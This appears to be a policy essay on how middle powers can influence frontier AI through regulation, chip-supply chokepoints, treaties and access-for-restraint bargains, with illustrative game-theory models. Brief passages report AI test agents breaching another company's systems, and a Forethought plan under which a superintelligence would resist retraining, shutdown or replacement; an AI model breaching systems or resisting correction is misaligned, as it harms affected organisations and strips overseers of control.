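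The EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data. After paying for that, many had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it. It also reports the counterargument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code would find separate versions too expensive.

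Developers have already adapted products for a single region. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. A company can also keep a product out of a market, as Meta did in the EU in 2024 with a model that handles images.

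### The EU AI Act in force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the number used for Grok 4. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

Few developers would want to lose the EU's market of 450 million mostly well-off people, and the EU can impose large fines on those that break its AI rules. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can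 fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's owner, Alphabet, that could exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The maximum fine for refusing to hand over information is lower, at 1% of turnover.

The European Commission's AI Office has a small staff. Of its 140 staff members, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Office began by requesting information from more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, so it has about one evaluator per company. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic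 how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An open letter that month urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own statements.

In July 2026 the EU also amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). These delays mainly help companies that sell or use applications. The EU did not postpone the part of the Act most likely to affect frontier AI, which is enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

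The United States has threatened to retaliate against European technology rules in general. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 President Trump threatened "substantial tariffs and export restrictions on chips" against countries that hinder American digital companies. In December American trade officials said they would treat any country that copied the EU's approach the same way. On 24 July 2026 Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a law that lets the president penalise unfair trade practices. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies through fines. The Commission could not yet fine model developers under the AI Act, so his complaint concerned other laws. *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, supported him and called the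 EU's rules discriminatory.

The threat to restrict chips matters most for AI, because the EU's planned gigafactories would need American chips. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, nevertheless said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Answering regulators' questions is only a small burden for developers, so a large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much better test of the EU's leverage.

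### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules elsewhere. They chose 19 states and territories and the EU, none of which hosted a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. They covered nine regions and chose places partly because they could read the languages. The group was varied, as measured by a score based on economic weight, military strength, computing resources and other factors, with Kenya lowest and France highest. The sample is not random, so its percentages do not describe dependent states in general.

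The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing serious risks, testing AI, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

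Few of the binding rules apply to companies that build models. Brazil's binding rules cover courts, elections and crime, while Britain's are in laws on online safety and policing. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding and two apply to model developers, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The study's abstract counts only the EU provision, but its detailed findings include South Korea's.) Most testing provisions let organisations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

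South Korea's law reserves its strictest duties for models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that are also state of the art and pose severe risks. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's. No South Korean developer has reached 10²⁶, so for now only foreign models can fall into the top category. This gives South Korea leverage over foreign developers, but it also gives Washington a reason to object.

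Because the study records only what the documents require, it can understate unwritten pressure on companies. The sample contains no binding AI rules from Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to test it, and to retest it after a major update. A government can use its purchasing power like this without passing a law, but only companies that want its business have to comply.

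European rules can also spread because other governments copy them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with the view that the AI Act is one of several approaches governments can learn from. The survey fits the second view better so far, because other jurisdictions have taken up the EU's idea of high-risk uses but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

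### Leicht's criticism of regulation

Anton Leicht, who favours importing frontier AI in exchange for sites and electricity, thinks dependent states should stop trying to regulate how others develop it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a frontier developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight. He thinks such rules spread best when officials work out the details before politicians notice, as they did with data protection, but that AI is now too prominent for this. He also doubts that the EU AI Act's transparency rules add much to SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI.

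Leicht also objects that if a government uses its limited influence over Washington to make frontier models safer for everyone, it has less left to protect its own economy. He would rather see it prepare for AI-assisted crime and help its workers and companies adapt.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments have already done what Leicht recommends, since their rules mainly cover how people buy and use AI. They add that if several large economies set the same requirements for AI systems entering their markets, developers everywhere would have a reason to comply. This would help only if the requirements applied to the model itself, because otherwise developers could again change only the documents.

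García-Herrero and Dutta agree that rules alone are weak, because whoever controls the chips and models can withdraw them in a serious dispute. They offer a different answer, which is for states to share enough computing power to keep essential services running. This reserve would not stop Washington from restricting new chips. But if European ministries could run open-weight models on machines already installed in Europe, the Commission could fine an American developer without fearing that the ministries would lose their AI services the next day.

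### Hosting production and owning the firm

Leverage over physical supplies depends on who can stop them. A 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia showed why Liu and Turobov distinguish a country's companies from the production on its territory. Nexperia had its headquarters in the Netherlands, a Chinese owner and a large packaging plant in China. In September, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over the company's decisions. China responded by blocking exports from the plant, and European carmakers soon ran short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

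A state can also lose control of an industry that stays on its soil. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. DeepMind's researchers still work in London, but Google, an American company, decides what happens to their models. Chatham House calls this a major strategic loss and advises governments to review foreign purchases of such companies.

Governments may overlook some of the supply-chain positions they hold. In 117 policy documents, Liu and Turobov found that a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four of its 137 elements: public investment, technical standards, rules on hosting data, and datasets. A third of the 137 elements were never mentioned. The documents tended to cover visible things such as language models and omit materials, packaging and networking equipment.

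### Lithography machines, chips, memory and sites

The strongest position is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. The Dutch state does not own the company but can refuse export licences. In 2018 it licensed the sale of one machine to a Chinese customer. After American pressure, it did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. Washington also has power over ASML because the company makes the machines' light sources in California. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019, so a rival starting now would probably need a decade or more. A Dutch refusal would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and only later their American customers.

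TSMC is also hard to replace. It announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so even the company that knew the process best needed more than four years. The Taiwanese government owns only about 6% of TSMC but can control its exports. If Taiwan stopped selling chips to American companies, Nvidia would lose most of its production within months. But Taiwan's most important industry would lose its main customers, and Taiwan might lose American protection against China.

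In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, a much weaker customer, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks. Taiwan risked little because South Africa buys few of its chips, but it could expect a threat against the United States to be riskier.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and their only large competitor is America's Micron. The South Korean government owns neither company but can restrict exports of sensitive technology. If it restricted memory exports, AI chip production would slow as soon as stocks ran out. Replacing the South Korean supply would take several years, since Micron began building a new factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first output only in 2027. But a restriction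 would also put South Korea at risk, because chips accounted for about a quarter of its exports in 2025 and both companies need American permission to equip their factories in China.

Japan's experience in 2019 shows the risk of withholding a chip material. During a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japan. The factories kept running, South Korea paid for local substitutes, and some Japanese suppliers lost sales. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

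Energy and sites for data centres are easier to replace. The host government controls the land, the permits and the electricity, but usually not the companies that own the machines. A new data centre takes roughly two years to build in the fastest countries, and a company with spare machines elsewhere can move some work much sooner. If the host shut a data centre down, it would lose rent and customers, and the idle chips would lose value every month. The host therefore has the most influence before construction or when a company wants to expand. The Emirates were in the first position when they negotiated their alignment with the United States.

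### What a refusal would cost each side

Suppose a supplier state with an economy of $1 trillion refuses to sell $20 billion of chipmaking machines a year. A producer state with an economy of $30 trillion relies on the chips those machines make. Its chip suppliers' existing machines keep working, so it loses nothing in the first year. It then loses $100 billion of new chips in the second year and $200 billion in the third. If the producer state retaliates by cutting off cloud services, the supplier state loses a further $30 billion a year. All these numbers are assumed.

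| Loss, in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Total as a share of one year's economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier state, no retaliation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 6% |
| Supplier state, with retaliation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 15% |
| Producer state | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1% |

The producer state loses more money, but the supplier state loses far more relative to its size and has to endure a year of losses before the refusal hurts anyone else. Unequal dependence therefore puts the supplier at a disadvantage, even though it controls something irreplaceable. Withholding finished chips or memory would hurt the producer sooner, but the supplier would also lose more in sales.

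The supplier's threat to stop selling machines is more believable if the producer has already cut off cloud services, because the supplier is then losing $30 billion a year anyway and refusing to sell adds only $20 billion. The producer can avoid its own $300 billion loss by restoring the services. A position like ASML's is therefore better suited to deterring a cut-off than to winning new concessions. Leicht says using such leverage would be "economically suicidal", but he thinks desperate governments might try it.

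### Why these positions are hard to combine

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to frontier AI. The essay presents this as a less daunting first step than building a joint frontier model, which Leicht has also suggested. Reed reports Leicht's estimate for such a model as something like $500 billion over four years.

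One state that controls a chokepoint can restrict a whole supply chain, so a second state's refusal may add little leverage. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its machines, the most advanced chip factories would eventually be unable to expand. A refusal by Taiwan as well would make the shortage come sooner. A coalition would mainly help its members withstand retaliation, because they could compensate one another for their losses. Unless they promise to do so, each state has good reason to wait for another to refuse first.

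Each member could also get a better deal by leaving. The United States could offer South Korea guaranteed chips and military support if it kept selling memory, which would leave the remaining members with less leverage. Leicht argues that a related proposal, in which middle powers would jointly threaten digital infrastructure to influence American AI development, would also greatly reward defection. Taiwan and South Korea would find an American offer especially hard to refuse because they rely on the United States for their defence.

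Market power and physical supplies are also controlled by different governments. García-Herrero and Dutta scored seven major economies and found that the EU and India were strong in regulation but weak in production, while Taiwan was the reverse. In principle they could help one another. But the EU cannot offer Dutch machines on its own in return for better access to AI, because the Dutch government decides on export licences. Regulators would also struggle to act together, since their laws define the covered models differently. A common threshold would still be easier to agree on than a joint refusal to supply chips, because no one would have to stop selling anything.

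### States with little to withhold

Most low-income states have neither a large market nor a supply-chain position that is hard to replace. Liu and Turobov found that companies from many countries in Africa, South America and South-East Asia supplied few parts of the supply chain, often in only one or two of its 14 layers. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding rules for AI developers in the twenty-jurisdiction study, but neither has passed them. Even if they passed these rules, a developer could leave either market at little cost.

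The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a partial exception because it mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled after it suspended exports in February 2025. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so withholding it would put little pressure on AI companies. Foreign companies run most of the large mines, and China refines most of the ore. The government could earn more from cobalt but could not use it to bargain for chips.

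A small state can sometimes use another regulator's power. Schwab and colleagues describe how a government could keep a database of serious AI incidents and share it with the EU's AI Office, which can question developers, test their models and restrict sales in Europe. A model failure in Kenya could then lead to an EU investigation. But the Office would choose which cases to pursue and could order changes only for the European market, so Kenyans would benefit only if the developer found it cheaper to fix the model everywhere than only in Europe.

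## What unequal computing power means for cooperation on AI safety

A state without frontier AI developers can still be harmed by accidents at foreign ones. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that a local failure like this could spread across borders, and that stopping this one does not guarantee that humans can reliably control more capable agents.

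The concentration of computing power could make an agreement on AI safety easier to reach, because two governments have authority over most of the chips. But it also gives other governments reasons to distrust whatever those two decide.

### Few parties and countable chips

An inspector can find a large data centre more easily than an algorithm or a dataset, which anyone can copy unnoticed. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

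The United States and China host about 82% of the AI compute acquired since 2022, so a pact between them would cover most of that compute. Agreement is also more likely with fewer parties. If each government had a hypothetical 90% chance of accepting a text, two would both accept it 81% of the time, but twenty would all accept it only 12% of the time.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. In their draft treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

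| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | No new models on the scale of South Korea's A.X K1 or Switzerland's Apertus |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | A 70-billion-parameter model could train on at most about 240 billion more tokens |
| Training with more than 10²² operations but below these limits | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | The same model would need approval for anything above about 24 billion tokens |
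| Networking or housing together more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent | Allowed only in declared sites open to monitoring | One copy of Kimi K3 needs at least 18 |

Each party would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would weaken its limits. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one using 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations does today, about half the number used to train Grok 4.

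Finding every hidden chip would be much harder than finding the largest data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is not easy to count. A thousand concealed H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about a month, yet the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could use electricity records, intelligence and whistleblowers to narrow that range, but they would still be far more likely to catch a training run as large as Grok 4's than one just above the treaty's limit.

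Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. But the United States and China appear to be exploring narrower limits to keep the most powerful models away from malicious actors, according to the NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

### Whether two rivals would keep to a pause

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. They think both sides would prefer restraint because a technology strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Sceptics expect each side to cheat, because the first to build superintelligence would dominate the other. Katzke and Futerman reply that this mistakes the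 trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this holds. Their answer depends on the gap between the rivals, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

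A simplified version shows the reasoning. Score a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −C for both sides. If two equal rivals pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses can expect

0.85 − 0.15C.

Pausing is better if C, the ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good victory is, is above about 2.3. But if the rival is racing anyway, a state that pauses faces the same 15% risk and also loses the race. Joining the race then improves its expected result by 0.425, whatever the value of C. Both governments might therefore want a pause and still race, unless each can check what the other is doing.

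In the full model, rivals are most tempted to race when they are almost level. A wide gap makes it safer for the leader to pause, although the follower may then see a chance to overtake. The present American lead over China could therefore help or hurt a pact, depending on how much China fears catastrophe. The model has only two players, so it cannot show what other states would do.

### What the draft leaves to everyone else

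The draft treaty is open to nearly every state, but only two of them have a vote. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body for a four-year term. Both members must agree to any new Council decision, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits on AI training at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

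The Council may invite other states to its discussions and later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. Until then, a Swiss university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the text also has provisions for sanctioning others who try to build superintelligence, settling disputes, and leaving the agreement.

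These terms are fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, because the United States and China would have to stop frontier training too. But those two states would still have most of the world's chips for running existing models, and only they could decide when the halt ended. A treaty on these terms could therefore make everyone safer and preserve the ranking of states for decades.

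Governments outside the Council would have reason to object. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the monopolisation of computing power and the dominance of technologically advanced countries among the problems that international rules should solve. It recommends transparent procedures and takes the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as a model. Under the American-Chinese draft, by contrast, a state that lost a dispute with either Council member could not outvote that member.

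Excluded states could also undermine the pact. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A single European gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit for a new model in seven hours. If more governments build such centres because they distrust the United States and China, inspectors would have to watch more sites, and more governments would have to agree to the pact.

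Distrust also makes open-weight models more attractive, and no treaty can recall copies already downloaded. The draft therefore aims only to prevent large modifications and would not cover small ones. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens might be enough to remove its safeguards, and would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the amount that would require approval.

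### Which states can regulate through compute

Without a treaty, a government can use computing power to regulate AI only if some of that power is on its territory. By Lehdonvirta and colleagues' reasoning, states in the Compute North could use audits to influence which models developers train, while those in the Compute South could only decide which systems may run on local machines. Poorer states in the Compute Desert could do neither, though rich states there might use diplomacy or build public supercomputers.

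Even states in the Compute North have less power over developers than the computing power they host suggests. If France demanded an audit that Virginia did not, developers could train in Virginia, and the rule would bind mainly those whose data cannot leave France. Rules on inference may be harder to avoid because distant servers add delay, but many services can tolerate it.

Schwab and colleagues point out that other states can still affect how companies deploy models and what developers have to demonstrate. For instance, a government might require a hospital's supplier to show test results or to report failures within a few days. To do this, the government needs people who can judge the evidence more than it needs a lot of chips.

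### Testing and reporting across borders

Ten governments and regional bodies cooperate on testing through a network founded in 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not among them, and Kenya is the only African member. The network met in Seoul in 2026 to discuss evaluation methods.

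In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member, CAISI, has since said it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for rigorous measurement (NIST (2026)). This is normal for a government agency, but it gives the other members a reason to want their own evidence.

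AI safety institutes in other countries can't always get the information that the British and American institutes have. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) explains that these two have more direct access to developers' information because the developers are in their jurisdictions. If they passed everything on, leaks could help criminals or expose trade secrets, and developers might stop cooperating. If they shared too little, the other institutes would have to trust their findings without being able to check them. Open-weight models partly avoid this problem. Kimi K3 is one, so any institute with enough computing power can repeat the British and American tests of it.

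Two scientific efforts include more countries. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), 29 national governments back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *Consensus* proposes a research agenda to accompany that report, and argues that rivals can share some safety findings without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do in aviation.

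The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 experts from all regions, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and it first met in March 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach was its first on a single subject.

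The UN's AI panel gives states without an AI safety institute a source of advice that neither Washington nor the developers control. Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies must be politically acceptable to governments without letting governments shape the science. None of these bodies can order a developer to do anything. The panel's brief recommends adapting practices such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and a state could adopt both for the systems it buys without waiting for other states.

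### Access in return for restraint

Governments that control chips and models could offer other states access in exchange for accepting safety rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, is the best-known version of this proposal. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they control most of the chip supply chain, but most states willing to follow the rules could join.

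An international organisation would set common standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to frontier chips and software. In return, members that gained less from AI could choose from benefits such as subsidised models, reserved computing capacity, help with local adaptation, or cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help design these benefits from the start, since many poorer countries feel that nuclear aid programmes fell short of their promises.

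Other proposals use similar incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes joint research laboratories and a scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put pressure on outsiders, but it would also hurt a small member that traded heavily with an uncertified neighbour.

O'Keefe identifies a difficulty in designing the benefits. If a state can keep shared chips and model weights after breaking the rules, they may help it build something dangerous. But if the suppliers can take everything back, the state remains as dependent as before. A home reserve would protect a government from justified cut-offs as well as unfair ones. Suppliers could reduce this conflict by letting each member keep enough chips to run public services but too few to train a frontier model. The 900 H100s in the earlier reserve example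 would take more than forty years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

The American order of June 2026 made it harder to win support for such a bargain. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop where experts discussed the order five days later. Many dependent states worried less about the hacking ability that had prompted the order than about an American "kill switch". The memo suggests that Washington could offer assured access in exchange for safety commitments, but lists three obstacles. Many governments do not trust American promises, many have nothing the United States wants, and many regard catastrophic risks as remote compared with lost jobs and slow development.

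### A test for joining

A state's decision can be reduced to a simple test. Let B be the benefit of assured access, q the chance that the supplier keeps its promise, S the gain in safety from joining, and A the value of acting alone. The state joins if

qB + S > A.

S should include only the safety that the state's own membership adds. If the United States and China prevent a catastrophe, states that stayed out benefit too. S may therefore be close to zero for a small country, even if it takes the danger seriously.

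Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 100, S is 10 and A is 80, so the state joins if q is above 70%. The state thinks there is an 80% chance that the supplier is dependable and would break a promise 2% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is opportunistic and would break a promise 50% of the time. The chance that the supplier keeps a promise, q, is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 88%, so the state joins.

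Then the supplier breaks one promise. A dependable supplier would rarely do this but an opportunistic one often would, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the supplier is dependable falls from 80% to 14%. The state's estimate of q drops to 57%.

| Case | Chance the promise holds | Value of joining | Value of acting alone | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a cut-off | 88% | 98 | 80 | Yes |
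| After one cut-off | 57% | 67 | 80 | No |
| After a cut-off, with a reserve worth 50 if supply stops | 57% | 88 | 80 | Yes |
| After a cut-off, for a state with few alternatives | 57% | 67 | 30 | Yes |

A single cut-off is enough to stop the state from joining, and the supplier would then have to keep its word three times in a row before the state joined again. A reserve works faster, because the state joins despite its doubts if the reserve is worth at least 31 to it when supply stops.

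In the last row of the table, states with few alternatives still join the treaty, while states with their own chips and engineers stay out. This should worry anyone who wants a treaty to improve safety, because the states that stay out are the most able to build dangerous systems.

The June order probably did less damage than the example suggests, because Washington had not promised foreigners access to the models. Even so, a government that signed a safety agreement would want to know that the supplier could cut it off only if it broke the agreement, and that someone other than the supplier would decide whether it had.

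### Whether middle powers could slow a race

Some writers on superintelligence think that states outside the United States and China should try to influence the AI race itself. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explains why these states might feel they have to. It assumes that access to the best AI will largely decide which states are powerful, and that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Under these assumptions, the race ends with one side dominating the world, humans losing control of AI, or the losing side starting a war before it is too late to stop the leader.

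Under these assumptions, a middle power that sides with a superpower makes what the essay calls a "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to win, keep control of the AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence. If the chances of these were 60%, 80%, 80% and 70% (again invented), each assuming the earlier conditions were met, the wager would succeed 27% of the time. The essay's predictions are much less confident for the case where AI stops improving before it can automate research. Open models have also stayed within months of the frontier so far, which is evidence against the essay's assumption of an ever-growing lead.

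Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan in which allies would supply the United States with chips and political support in return for equal access to frontier AI. To make the bargain credible, they would keep the option of selling to China instead. Later they would insist that any American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought also considers letting allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

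The plan acknowledges large problems. To truly bind the United States, a superintelligence would have to resist American attempts to retrain, switch off or replace it, so Americans would be giving up power permanently. Allies would also struggle to verify that nobody could ever override it. The plan could also make a race worse, since governments that began to take superintelligence seriously might speed up its development. A threat to sell chips to China would narrow the gap between the two leaders, and Roussel and colleagues find racing most tempting when that gap is small.

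Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have instead proposed that middle powers try to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Their coalition would restrict trade with states outside an agreed inspection system, then impose sanctions and embargoes, and in extreme cases claim a right of self-defence. It would start once its members had at least a fifth of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and Japan together produce roughly a fifth of the output but have only about 7% of the population, so the coalition would probably need India or many smaller states.

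Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what stopping the race would take, but thinks such different governments would never accept it, given the rewards for leaving. Leicht also doubts the value of a campaign at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, because the UN cannot force a major power to act. Such campaigns may backfire if American voters come to see AI safety as a foreign attempt to control their companies.

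Leicht would rather see governments prepare for AI-assisted crime, which he thinks could hit middle powers first. Their populations are rich enough to attract criminals, and their governments may act more slowly than Washington. Better security for hospitals and power grids would help even if no other state did the same. It would do little against a superintelligence that escaped human control, so states that take that danger seriously would still need an agreement with the countries with most of the chips.
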